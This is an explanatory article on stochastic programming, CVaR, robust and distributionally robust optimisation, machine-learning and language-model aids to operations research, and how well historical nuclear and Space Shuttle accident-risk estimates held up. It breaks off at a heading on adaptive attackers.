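A power company that schedules hundreds of generators to meet uncertain demand has far too many possible plans to compare in a table. In stochastic programming, the planner writes down the costs, limits and scenarios, and an algorithm searches for the best plan. The NEOS Guide, an online reference on optimisation, describes the simplest version in three steps: the planner acts today, a random event happens overnight, and the planner corrects for its effects tomorrow.

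### The two-stage problem

In symbols, the planner looks for

min over x in X of { c·x + E[Q(x, ξ)] },

where Q(x, ξ) = min over y in Y of { q·y, subject to W·y ≥ h(ξ) − T·x }.

- *x* is the plan chosen now, *X* is the set of plans that the budget and other limits allow, and *c* holds the prices, so c·x is the cost of acting now.
- *ξ* (the Greek letter xi) stands for the uncertain quantities. Each of its possible values is a scenario, and *E* is the average over the scenarios, weighted by their probabilities.
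- *y* is the recourse, which the planner chooses once ξ is known. *Y* is the set of possible corrections, and *q* holds their prices.
- h(ξ) is what the scenario requires, T·x is the part of it that the plan already covers, and W·y is what the corrections add.
- Q(x, ξ) is therefore the cost of the cheapest correction that makes up the shortfall.

The plan *x* must be the same in every scenario, because the planner does not yet know which one will happen. *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Büyüktahtakın, 2026) calls this principle non-anticipativity. Without it, the algorithm would buy the right amount for each scenario.

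Suppose a company has to buy emergency cooling units for its plants before it knows how many the next crisis will require. A unit costs $1 million now and $6 million in a crisis. The company will need 2 units with probability 0.5, 4 with probability 0.3 and 10 with probability 0.2. Here *x* is the number of units it buys now, ξ is the number it needs, and *y* is the number it buys in the crisis, which must be at least ξ − x. Unused units have no resale value. The table gives the total cost in millions of dollars.

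| Units bought now | Cost if it needs 2 | Cost if it needs 4 | Cost if it needs 10 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 14 | 50 | 15.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 40 | 11.2 |
| 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 39 | 11.16 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A planner who ignores the uncertainty will plan for the average need, which is 4.2 units (the company can buy a smaller unit to cover the fraction), and budget $4.2 million. The plan's expected cost is $11.16 million, because there is a one-in-five chance that the company will have to buy another 5.8 units at the crisis price.

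The best plan is to buy 10 units, for $10 million. An extra unit costs $1 million and saves $6 million if the company needs it, so it is worth buying whenever the chance of needing it is above one in six. The chance that the company will need its fifth to tenth units is one in five, slightly above that threshold.

The $1.16 million difference between $11.16 million and $10 million is the value of the stochastic solution, a measure that the operations researcher John Birge analysed in 1982. If units cost only $3 million in a crisis, this value would fall to $80,000. The best plan would then be to buy 4 units, with a total expected cost of $7.6 million, and planning for the average would raise that to $7.68 million. The stochastic model is most useful when late corrections are expensive and the scenarios differ widely.

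A company that knew the need in advance would buy exactly that number and spend $4.2 million on average. Perfect foresight would save a further $5.8 million. This saving is the value of information, the most that any forecast could be worth.

### Limits on bad outcomes

Minimising the expected cost requires a price for every bad outcome. If nobody can agree on the price of a plant without cooling, the company can use a chance constraint instead, which limits the probability of a shortage:

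P(ξ > x) ≤ ε.

With a limit of 20 percent, the cheapest purchase is 4 units, since the company needs more than that exactly 20 percent of the time. Any lower limit, such as 5 percent, requires 10 units, so a small change in the limit or in the estimated probability can more than double the bill.

A chance constraint also does not depend on the size of a shortage. If the rare crisis required 100 units instead of 10, a plan with 4 units would still meet the 20 percent limit. Separate limits for each plant also do not protect the company as a whole. If ten plants each have an independent 5 percent chance of a shortage, the chance that at least one runs short is about 40 percent. A joint chance constraint limits that probability, but it usually makes the problem harder to solve.

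Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) does account for size, because it is the average cost over the worst cases. In the worst fifth of cases the company needs 10 units, so the CVaR is $40 million if it has bought 4 and $10 million if it has bought 10. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed how to calculate it without first working out which cases are the worst:

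CVaR(x) = min over α of { α + E[max(f(x, ξ) − α, 0)] / (1 − β) }.

Here f(x, ξ) is the total cost, and β is the share of cases outside the worst group, which is 0.8 for the worst fifth. α is a trial value for the cost at which the worst group begins. With 4 units and α at $4 million, the formula gives 4 + (0.2 × 36)/0.2 = 40. It gives 56 with α at zero and 50 with α at $50 million. No value of α gives less than 40, so the CVaR is $40 million.

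The lowest α that minimises the formula is the value-at-risk (VaR), a measure banks have long used. It is the smallest amount that the cost will stay within with probability β. The VaR is $4 million with 4 units and $10 million with 10, so a manager who minimised VaR would prefer 4 units. This is because VaR does not account for how bad the worst fifth of outcomes is.

Rockafellar and Uryasev also point out that the VaR of two portfolios together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. For example, a project that loses $10 million with probability 0.15 has a VaR of zero at the 80 percent level. Two such independent projects have a 28 percent chance of losing at least $10 million in total, so their joint VaR is $10 million. A firm that checked only the VaR of each project would see no risk in either. The CVaR of two portfolios together never exceeds the sum of their separate CVaRs. In this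 example, it is $7.5 million for each project and about $11 million for the two together.

The formula's main advantage is that a computer can search for the best plan *x* and the right α at the same time. If the costs are linear and the scenarios come from a sample, the search is a linear program, a problem in which all costs and limits are proportional to the quantities chosen. JuMP's *Two-stage stochastic programs*, a software tutorial, combines expected profit and CVaR in one such model. The choice of measure matters most when losses are lopsided. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that minimising CVaR, VaR or variance leads to the same investments for a portfolio with normally distributed losses and a binding minimum return.

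### Sampling the scenarios

A single linear program can include every scenario when there are only three, but 20 uncertain quantities with three possible values each produce about 3.5 billion scenarios. Planners therefore draw a random sample of scenarios, give each one equal weight and find the best plan for the sample. This method is called sample average approximation.

A small sample can lead to the wrong plan. If the cooling company draws five scenarios, there is a 33 percent chance that none of them needs 10 units. The program would then recommend at most 4 units and predict a cost of at most $4 million, although the true expected cost would be at least $11.2 million. With 100 scenarios, the sample still contains too few large crises 19 percent of the time, and the program again recommends 4 units. With 1,000 scenarios, this happens about 0.4 percent of the time.

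The predicted cost is also too low on average, because the program fits the plan to the scenarios in the sample. *Stochastic Dual Dynamic Programming and Its Variants* (Füllner and Rebennack, 2025) describes the usual check, which is to test the finished plan on fresh scenarios. The average cost in this test does not have this bias, and comparing it with the predicted cost gives an estimate of how far the plan could be from the best one.

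### Solving the problem in pieces

A program with thousands of scenarios may still be too large to solve at once. Benders decomposition, known in stochastic programming as the L-shaped method, splits it into a main problem that chooses the plan and a small separate problem for each scenario. The main problem uses a simplified estimate of the expected cost of corrections, and the scenario problems improve that estimate in rounds. The cooling company's problem takes three rounds to solve.

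1. The main problem starts by assuming that corrections are free, so it buys nothing. The scenario problems show that the corrections would cost $25.2 million on average, and that each unit bought in advance would reduce this by $6 million. This gives a cut, a straight line that the true cost can never fall below: 25.2 − 6x.
2. With this cut, the cheapest plan appears to be 4.2 units, at a total of $4.2 million. The scenario problems show that corrections would still cost $6.96 million, and that each further unit would save $1.2 million. The second cut is 12 − 1.2x.
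3. With both cuts, the cheapest plan is 10 units, at $10 million. The scenario problems confirm that it needs no corrections. The estimated and true costs agree, so no other plan can be cheaper.

The first cut leads the algorithm to the naive plan based on the average, and the second shows what is wrong with that plan. In each round, the main problem gives a lower limit on the best possible cost, and the best plan found so far gives an upper limit. A planner who stops early therefore knows the largest possible loss from doing so.

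The method depends on the expected correction cost being convex, which means that its graph never curves downwards, so a straight line that touches it at one point never rises above it. The cost is convex when the corrections can take any value, such as the output of a running generator, but not when they are all-or-nothing, such as starting another generator. Other kinds of cut exist for all-or-nothing corrections, but they give little information about any plan except the one just tested, so the algorithm may need many more rounds.

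### Many decisions in a row

The manager of a hydropower system must decide every month how much water to release. Releasing water now saves fuel, but if it leaves the reservoir empty in a dry season, the manager must burn expensive fuel or cut off customers. According to Füllner and Rebennack, planners typically look 60 months ahead and allow for 20 to 100 possible inflows each month. That makes between 10⁷⁸ and 10¹²⁰ scenarios, too many for any computer to list.

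In 1991, Mario Pereira and Leontina Pinto published stochastic dual dynamic programming (SDDP), a way around this that they developed for the Brazilian power system. For each month, the algorithm uses cuts to build an estimate of all later costs as a function of how much water is left.

1. In the forward pass, the algorithm draws one or more random sequences of inflows. It goes through the months in order, makes the cheapest choice each month according to its current estimates, and records the reservoir levels that result.
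2. In the backward pass, it starts at the last month. At each recorded level it solves that month's problem for every possible inflow, averages the results, and passes a new cut to the month before.
3. It repeats both passes until the estimates stop improving much.

The slope of a cut is the value of stored water, which is the amount that one more unit in the reservoir would save in later costs. With 20 possible inflows each month, one backward pass along one sequence requires solving about 1,200 small problems.

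The cuts give a reliable lower limit on the cost, but the forward passes only estimate the policy's expected cost from a sample. Füllner and Rebennack illustrate this with a three-stage problem whose lowest possible expected cost is 6.22. The first round gives a lower limit of 1.67 and a sampled cost of 6, which is below 6.22 because the sampled sequence happened to be cheap. Over ten rounds, the lower limit soon settles at 6.22, while the sampled cost keeps fluctuating. Users therefore usually test the final policy on 1,000 or more new sequences.

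Brazil's grid operator, ONS, still uses SDDP. *Modelling of nonlinear/nonconvex aspects in SDDP algorithms* (Diniz, 2023) describes a system with 162 hydroelectric plants and 386 thermal units, which planners schedule with a chain of three models. The first uses SDDP to cover up to ten years in monthly steps, with CVaR to guard against severe shortages. The second covers two months in weekly steps. The third covers a week in steps as short as half an hour and treats the future as known. Each of the first two models passes its estimate of later costs to the next, more detailed one.

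The planners have had to simplify the system because the computing time of SDDP can grow exponentially with the number of reservoirs. Their long-term model combines reservoirs in the same region into one, which may lead to worse decisions. The basic method also assumes that each month's inflow is independent of the previous month's, although dry months tend to follow dry months. Planners can correct this by including recent inflows in the system's state, but that adds to the computing time. A program that covers only 60 months will also empty the reservoirs in the last month, because the program assigns no value to leftover water. A common remedy is to plan for 120 months and use only the first 60.

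The Frank Russell Company, an investment firm, built a multistage stochastic program to plan investments for Yasuda Fire and Marine, a Japanese insurer that had to earn enough each year to pay interest on savings policies while building long-term wealth. Cariño and colleagues reported in 1994 that the resulting investments earned an extra ¥8.7 billion ($79 million) in the first two years, or 0.42 percentage points of return. This figure depends on an estimate of what Yasuda would have earned without the program, and two years is a short test of any investment strategy.

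### When the probabilities are wrong

The main objection to stochastic programming is that it requires probabilities that may be unknown. The cooling company buys 10 units because it puts the chance of a large crisis at 20 percent. Below 16.7 percent, the best plan is to buy 4. Few estimates of rare events are accurate enough to tell 20 percent from 15 percent. If the true chance is 10 percent, 4 units would have an expected cost of $7.6 million, which is $2.4 million less than 10 units. Buying too few can be worse. If the true chance is 40 percent, 4 units would have an expected cost of $18.4 million, which is $8.4 million more than 10 units.

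Robust optimisation does without probabilities. Shapiro (2009), in *Stochastic Programming*, sets the two approaches side by side. In the robust one, the planner specifies only a set of possible values for ξ and picks the plan whose worst result over that set is best:

min over x of { max over ξ in Ξ of F(x, ξ) },

where Ξ is the set and *F* is the total cost. For the cooling company the worst case is a need for 10 units, and the robust plan is to buy 10, the same as before. But suppose that an engineer points out that a crisis requiring 30 units is conceivable, with a probability of perhaps one in 1,000. The robust plan is now to buy 30 units for $30 million. Buying 10 would have an expected cost of about $10.1 million, so the protection costs nearly $20 million. The planner no longer has to estimate probabilities, but has to decide what counts as possible, and the result can depend entirely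 on the most extreme case in the set.

In 2004, Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a less costly version, which assumes a limit on how many things will go wrong at once. Suppose that each of ten plants needs one cooling unit normally and three in an emergency, and that the plants can share units. Full protection requires 30 units. A planner who assumes that at most three plants will have an emergency at once needs only 16. If each plant has an independent 10 percent chance of an emergency, 16 units will be too few only 1.3 percent of the time. A heatwave that affects every plant would make the assumption much less safe, for the same reason that a common cause can make duplicate pumps fail together.

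Distributionally robust optimisation is a compromise. The planner gives a set of plausible probability distributions and chooses the plan with the lowest expected cost under the worst of them:

min over x of { max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[F(x, ξ)] },

where 𝒫 is the set of distributions and E_P is the average under the distribution *P*. Suppose that the cooling company is sure only that the chance of needing 10 units is between 5 and 30 percent, and that the chance of needing 4 is still 30 percent. Under the worst distribution, 4 units have an expected cost of $14.8 million, so the company buys 10. If the true chance is 5 percent, 4 units would have had an expected cost of only $5.8 million, and the company has paid $4.2 million for the protection. If it can narrow the range to between 5 and 15 percent, it can safely buy 4, since their expected cost is then at most $9.4 million.

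CVaR has the same structure, because the average cost over the worst fifth of cases equals the highest expected cost you can get by multiplying the probabilities of some scenarios by up to five and reducing the others so that the total stays at 100 percent. For the company with 4 units, this raises the chance of a large crisis from 20 to 100 percent and the expected cost to $40 million. A planner who minimises CVaR therefore also gets some protection against wrong probabilities.

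The size of the set is hard to choose. If it is too small, it may leave out the true distribution, and then the guarantee may not hold, but enlarging it too much makes the plan as expensive as the fully robust one. Planners with plenty of data can centre the set on the observed frequencies and shrink it as the data accumulate, but for rare failures they must rely mostly on judgement. Neither approach's guarantee covers a scenario that the planner has left out.

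### What machine learning has changed

In 2025 and 2026, researchers used machine learning mainly to solve large problems faster and to help write the models.

Calculating the correction cost for every scenario is usually the slowest part of solving a two-stage problem. A neural network can learn to predict this cost from solved examples, and the optimiser can then use the prediction instead. The optimiser will favour plans whose cost the network underestimates, and an exact calculation for the chosen plan will reveal the error. But if the network overestimates the cost of a good plan, the optimiser will avoid it and the error will go undetected.

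*Learning to Solve Two-Stage Stochastic Unit Commitment Problems with Quality Guarantees* (Fusco, Lodi and Marla, 2026) deals with both errors. The problem is to decide a day ahead which power stations to switch on, before demand and renewable output are known. The method combines a neural network with exact cuts, and the optimiser can override the network's prediction at a penalty, which shrinks if the search stalls. Only the exact cuts count towards the lower limit on the cost, so a bad prediction can slow the search without making the guarantee false.

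On standard test grids with 9 to 118 connection points and up to 100 scenarios, the method matched the cost of the exact solution every time. It was up to 214 times faster than solving the full problem directly when some generators could start at short notice. On the smallest grid with ten scenarios, however, it was about five times slower. Using the network alone was faster than the full method, but on one grid its plans cost up to 4 percent too much. Preparation took from a few hours to about 48 hours per grid, so the method suits an operator who solves a similar problem every day. The guarantee covers only the sampled scenarios, so it does not protect against a poor sample.

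Other work shows similar gains in speed. *DCEmbed* (2026) tests a faster way to optimise over a neural network, on a problem with 16 yes-or-no decisions and 4,913 scenarios. The method took about 19 seconds, compared with 96 for an existing commercial tool. Both found the plan that is best according to the network, which is actually the best only if the network is accurate. *Scalable Solution of the Stochastic Multi-path Traveling Salesman Problem via Neural Networks* (2026) applies a neural network to delivery routes with uncertain travel costs, and reports much shorter solving times with routes of comparable quality.

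Language models can also write the optimization models and the algorithms that solve them. Talebi (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Automatic Formulation for Stochastic Optimization Models*, asked several versions of ChatGPT to turn written descriptions into two-stage and chance-constrained programs. GPT-4-Turbo did best, with carefully structured prompts. Newer models need much less help. Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a single plain prompt for each of ten classes of problem, including how much stock to order when demand is uncertain. The model had to write one algorithm per class before seeing the test cases. In every class, the algorithm's average result either beat the best published method in the comparison or came within 0.1 percent of it. The results were substantially worse when the prompt covered a much broader class of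 queueing problems.

Baek gave the model the exact mathematics and every parameter, but real clients seldom provide either. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on 31 tasks from paid consulting projects, with the clients' original data and a simulated client who answered questions. A plan scored zero if it broke any of the client's requirements, and otherwise was scored relative to the human experts' solution. The best model, Grok 4.6, met all the requirements in 88 percent of its attempts and scored 87 percent of the experts' result overall. Among plans that met the requirements, every model averaged between 97 and 101 percent of the experts' result. Plans that broke a requirement accounted for about six-sevenths of Grok's shortfall, and Wang and colleagues trace such failures to mistakes in formulating the problem as well as in writing the code.

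## How accurate have the estimates been?

A small error in one probability is enough to make the cooling company buy the wrong number of units, and estimates of severe accidents have often been wrong by much more. Nuclear power provides the best data for checking these estimates, because analysts have published estimated accident rates since the 1970s and the world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year).

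### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

The Reactor Safety Study's 1974 draft estimated the chance of a core melt at 6 in 100,000 per reactor-year, or one in 17,000. This was the average for two plants, with 8 in 100,000 for Surry in Virginia and 4 in 100,000 for Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania (Erdmann, Fullwood and colleagues, *Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, 1977). The final version of October 1975 lowered the average to 5 in 100,000, or one in 20,000. NRC's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975) attributes the change to corrections of minor errors. The team had also added electrical fires like the one at Browns Ferry, but this barely affected the total.

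The NRC announced the results confidently, telling the public that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. Critics objected that the calculations were far too uncertain for such comparisons, and Congressman Morris Udall asked for an independent group to correct the impression they gave. The NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study.

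Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the combination of event trees and fault trees sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They could not tell whether the Reactor Safety Study's core-melt figure was too high or too low, but were certain that the study had understated its uncertainty. It had too little data, handled common-cause failures poorly and used some incorrect statistical methods. It also gave operators no credit for improvising, as they had at Browns Ferry, which tended to make its risk estimate too high. One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than operating experience alone could prove.

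The industry's analysts thought the study was too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* concludes that the average was probably 12 times too high and at most four times too low. But it also estimates that the error bars were 13 times too narrow, so both sides agreed that the study claimed too much precision.

On 18 January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Its chairman sent Congress a statement saying that the commission no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). The commission still allowed its staff to use the method to compare designs and to rank accident sequences where they had enough data.

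Ten weeks later, a pump failure at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania caused a relief valve to open, and the valve stuck open. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The Reactor Safety Study had foreseen this type of accident. It listed small leaks and operator error among the main contributors to risk, and it predicted that the containment building could hold in most of the radioactive material after severe core damage. But Bartel (2016) notes that the study had no sequence in which operators turned off pumps they needed because they misread a meter.

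The accident revived interest in the method. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that official investigations called for more risk assessment, and that by 1982 the NRC's chairman considered it important for licensing, new designs and inspections. The 1975 study had also drawn attention to the risk of a complete loss of electrical power. The NRC issued a rule on such blackouts in 1988, and in 2011 a blackout caused by a tsunami led to three meltdowns at Fukushima.

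### Estimating the rate from near misses

Lewis and his colleagues had recommended analysing near misses with the same methods as hypothetical accidents. The analyst starts from a real incident, marks the safeguards that failed, and uses an event tree to calculate the probability that the remaining ones would have failed too. Adding up these probabilities and dividing by the reactor-years of operation gives an estimated rate of core damage. Suppose a fleet has run for 400 reactor-years, with one core-damage accident, which counts as 1, and five near misses that each had a one-in-ten chance of leading to core damage. The estimate is 1.5/400, or about one core-damage accident per 267 reactor-years.

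*Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982) applied this approach to about 19,400 incident reports from American reactors between 1969 and 1979. It identified 169 precursors, of which 52 had at least about a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to severe core damage. It estimated the rate of severe core damage at between one in 590 and one in 220 per reactor-year, which is 34 to 90 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure.

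About half of that estimate came from Three Mile Island. According to the report's preface, the figure could be two or three times too low, or ten to 100 times too high. Many of the rates for initiating events and failed safeguards were within a factor of ten of those in the Reactor Safety Study, but errors of that size in two successive steps can multiply to a factor of 100.

The NRC did not adopt the estimate. Purple (1982), in *Board Notification*, told the NRC's licensing boards that changes made after Three Mile Island and other incidents should remove about 85 percent of the risk. That would leave a rate between one in 3,900 and one in 1,500, still five to 13 times the 1975 figure. The deduction is reasonable if engineers have fixed the weaknesses that mattered most, but an analyst who discounts every past accident because engineers have since fixed its cause will always predict that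 the future is safe.

The plants' owners calculated much lower risks from the same incidents than the NRC did. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2017) reports that the industry's figures averaged 11.8 percent of the NRC's for the ten most serious precursors, and 12.7 percent for ten serious safety violations after 2000. Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, concludes that the gap had hardly narrowed. However, the first average includes Three Mile Island, where both sides put the probability of core damage at 100 percent because it had happened. Without it, the industry's figures averaged only about 2 percent of the NRC's, so the gap seems to have narrowed from a factor of about 50 to a factor of eight, which is still large for two groups examining the same events. Part of the later gap may come from the choice of cases, since these were violations that the NRC had rated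 as serious.

### Counting real accidents

Dividing the number of core-damage accidents by the reactor-years of operation avoids the need for event trees. The division is easy, but analysts disagree about what to count. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, includes only commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel melted. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, use a longer list of meltdowns, as does Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*

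| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years | One accident per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raju, Fukushima as three accidents | 8 | 15,247 | 1,906 reactor-years |
| Raju, Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 2,541 reactor-years |
| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque | 10 | 14,500 | 1,450 reactor-years |
| Visualizing Energy | 10 | 19,000 | 1,900 reactor-years |

Rose and Sweeting (2016) arrive at one in 3,704. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts only three to five events, depending on whether Fukushima counts as one or three. Raju's list also includes smaller accidents, such as the melting of 50 kilograms of fuel at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969.

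Raju counts Fukushima as three accidents because each of the three damaged reactors contributes its own operating years to the total. This is right for estimating how many reactors will suffer damage. But a single tsunami disabled all three, so they provide little more evidence about how often such disasters occur than one accident would.

Assumptions about progress affect the estimate even more than the count of accidents does. If the accident rate has been constant, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque estimate it at about one per 1,500 reactor-years. If it has changed steadily, their best fit is a fall of about 11 percent a year, to about one per 31,000 reactor-years by 2011. The second figure is close to those from risk assessments, which put the average for American plants at one per 50,000 in 2008. However, Rose and Sweeting found little or no sign that the industry had learned from accidents.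 There have been too few accidents to establish whether the rate has fallen.

The 1975 estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year is hard to reconcile with the worldwide record. If it were right for every reactor, fewer than one accident would have been expected by the end of 2012, and the chance of six or more would have been about one in 7,000. But the study covered two American plants and left out external floods, while the worldwide list includes Chernobyl and other reactors whose designs the study did not examine. American commercial reactors of the types in the study have had one core melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. The estimate implies about a 22 percent chance of at least one melt in that time, so their record does not rule it out.

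Manufacturers have since published much lower figures for new designs, such as one in 1.4 million for the French EPR. Raju calculates that rates this low are inconsistent with the accident record, even allowing for steady improvement. The accidents happened at older reactors, so they are better evidence against the method used to calculate the figure than against the EPR itself. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that almost all statistical studies find that risk assessments dramatically underestimate accidents. The studies use many of the same accidents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

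### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the breakup of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

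NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. The chance of at least two losses is about 39 percent under the engineers' estimate and less than one in a million under the managers'. Two losses are enough to reject the managers' estimate, but too few to show that the engineers' estimate was exactly right.

NASA later used its risk model and 30 years of flight experience to reconstruct how the risk had changed. It put the risk at about one in ten for the first flight and one in 90 by the end of the programme. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013) describes the change as a series of steps instead of a smooth improvement, and notes that the risk sometimes rose when NASA gave up safety margins to improve performance. The reconstruction benefits from hindsight, since its model includes the failures that destroyed both shuttles. If the risk had been one in ten for each of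 the 24 flights before the Challenger accident, the chance of completing them all safely would have been only 8 percent, so NASA may have been lucky or the reconstruction may be too pessimistic.

### When separate teams analyse the same plant

Another test is to have several teams analyze the same plant and compare their estimates. The teams can all make the same mistake, but if their estimates differ widely, most of the estimates must be wrong.

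The European Commission's research centre at Ispra, which ran the comparison of human-error estimates, also organised similar comparisons for chemical plants. In the first, between 1988 and 1990, 11 teams analysed an ammonia storage site, and their risk estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. In a later project called ASSURANCE, seven teams from different countries analysed another ammonia facility. Lauridsen and colleagues (2002) again reported large differences in the estimated frequencies and consequences of the same accidents. The teams had used different failure data, assumptions and calculation methods.

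The teams that used probabilities nevertheless largely agreed on which accidents were most important. This agreement depended on their shared approach, since teams that ranked the accidents by consequences alone came to quite different conclusions.

### Missing scenarios

The oldest explanation for estimates that are too low is that analysts leave out scenarios. Each omission lowers the total, and analysts can't detect it from the calculation. Lewis and colleagues accepted that no event tree can be complete in a mathematical sense, but they asked analysts to show with reasonable assurance that the omitted scenarios would add little to the risk.

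Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group who later directed research at the NRC, said in 2015 that the Reactor Safety Study had captured all the important accident sequences. This is true of broad categories such as "loss of all power", but less true of the detailed paths that determine an accident's frequency, such as operators turning off the pumps at Three Mile Island or a tsunami disabling 12 of Fukushima's 13 backup generators.

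Near misses can reveal a path missing from an event tree before it causes a disaster. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse operators also cut back the emergency cooling, but they noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, and its core was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer called for new instructions to operators, but the instructions had not reached Three Mile Island by the time of its accident in March 1979. Analysts could have added the path to their trees 18 months before the accident if someone had passed on the information.

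### Causes that trees leave out

Delays like this are one reason some researchers look for the causes of accidents in organisations as well as equipment. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and affect one another too quickly for people to intervene. An extra safeguard can complicate such a system and create new ways for it to fail. The relief valve at Three Mile Island, for example, was itself a safety device.

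Other researchers replied that air traffic control and aircraft carriers are also complex and fast-moving but have few serious accidents, which they credited to training and a habit of reporting mistakes. Perrow's theory is hard to test because researchers have not agreed on how to measure how complex or tightly connected a system is.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, offers both a criticism and a method based on her Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). In this model, accidents result from inadequate control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. For example, NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999 because the sensors registered a jolt as the legs unfolded, and the software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines too early.

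The related method of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. For the chemical plant, they might go as follows:

1. The analysts define the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, such as a reactor too hot for its vessel.
2. They draw who or what controls the reactor, including managers, the operator and the automatic quench, with the commands each gives and the information each receives.
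3. For every command, they ask what would happen if it were missing, given when it should not be, badly timed, or stopped too soon. An operator might turn off the quench early, for example, while part of the reactor is still hot.
4. They look for reasons. The sensor may be close to the water inlet, where the liquid cools first, or managers may penalise operators for ruined batches.

The plant's event tree classes the quench as a success on this path because it started when the temperature rose. STPA can therefore find accidents that the tree omits. But it does not give their frequencies, so it cannot show whether the plant meets a risk threshold or whether a new sensor is worth its price. Analysts can add these scenarios to an event tree, although they may have little data on how often operators turn off a quench to save a batch.

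Defenders of risk assessment reply that failure rates from real plants already reflect real management. That argument works for an average organisation, but in a badly run one, poor maintenance can both cause more disturbances (initiating events) and weaken the safeguards against them. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) points out that standard models miss this link because they treat initiating events as independent of the state of the plant's safeguards.

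### Errors in the argument itself

A very low estimate may also be wrong because the argument behind it contains a mistake. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg separate the probability that an argument gives from the probability that someone should believe after reading it. If *X* is the accident and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

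Suppose that an argument gives a probability of one in a billion, has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the probability of the accident would be one in 1,000 if it were flawed. The result is

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million, 1,000 times the original figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term. A more detailed calculation that lowered the first figure to one in a trillion would hardly change the result, but a check that halved the chance of a flaw would halve it.

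Serious technical calculations do contain such flaws. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists expected an explosion of about 6 megatons. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. That lithium also reacted, and the explosion reached 15 megatons.

The same formula applies to reactors. Suppose that a risk assessment has a 10 percent chance of being seriously flawed, and that if it is, the accident rate is one in 1,000 per reactor-year. The 1975 estimate of one in 20,000 then becomes about one in 6,900, and the EPR's one in 1.4 million becomes about one in 9,900. The original estimates make the EPR 70 times safer, but after allowing for possible flaws, a reader can be confident only that it is about 1.4 times safer.

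The main objection is that both new inputs are guesses, so the formula can produce almost any answer. A flawed argument can also reach a correct conclusion or overestimate the risk. These are good reasons not to treat the adjusted figure as precise, but they do not justify accepting "one in a billion" at face value, which assumes that the argument has no chance of being flawed.

Adding a second, independent argument can help much more than refining the first. If two arguments each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the example's total falls to about two in a billion. Two teams that rely on the same data or theory will not get this benefit, because one mistake can undermine both of their arguments.

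### Rankings and absolute numbers

Errors that make the total wrong often leave the ranking of causes unchanged. In the chemical plant, both paths to a runaway require the quench to fail. If it fails three times as often as the analyst thought, runaways are three times as frequent, but the path on which the operator does not act still accounts for more than 90 percent of them. Likewise, the Reactor Safety Study's estimate that large pipe breaks would cause far fewer core melts than other events could be right even if every frequency in the study was too low.

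A missing scenario can also change the ranking. An analyst who overlooked the shared sensor would wrongly rank operator training above a second sensor.

The owner could rank the safety measures correctly and still spend the wrong amount on them. If the estimated accident frequencies were all ten times too high, separate sensors would still prevent more runaways than training would, but they would save $8,800 a year instead of $88,000, which is less than their cost of $40,000.

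## What changes when the hazard is an opponent who adapts?

If the owner of the chemical plant published its safety plan, the quench valve would still stick 0.7 percent of the time, though better maintenance could change that figure. But a saboteur could read the plan and disable the valve on a day when the operator is away. People who want to cause harm look for weak points, so the probability that they attack a target depends on how well the defender has protected both that target and everything else.

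### How protection moves an attack

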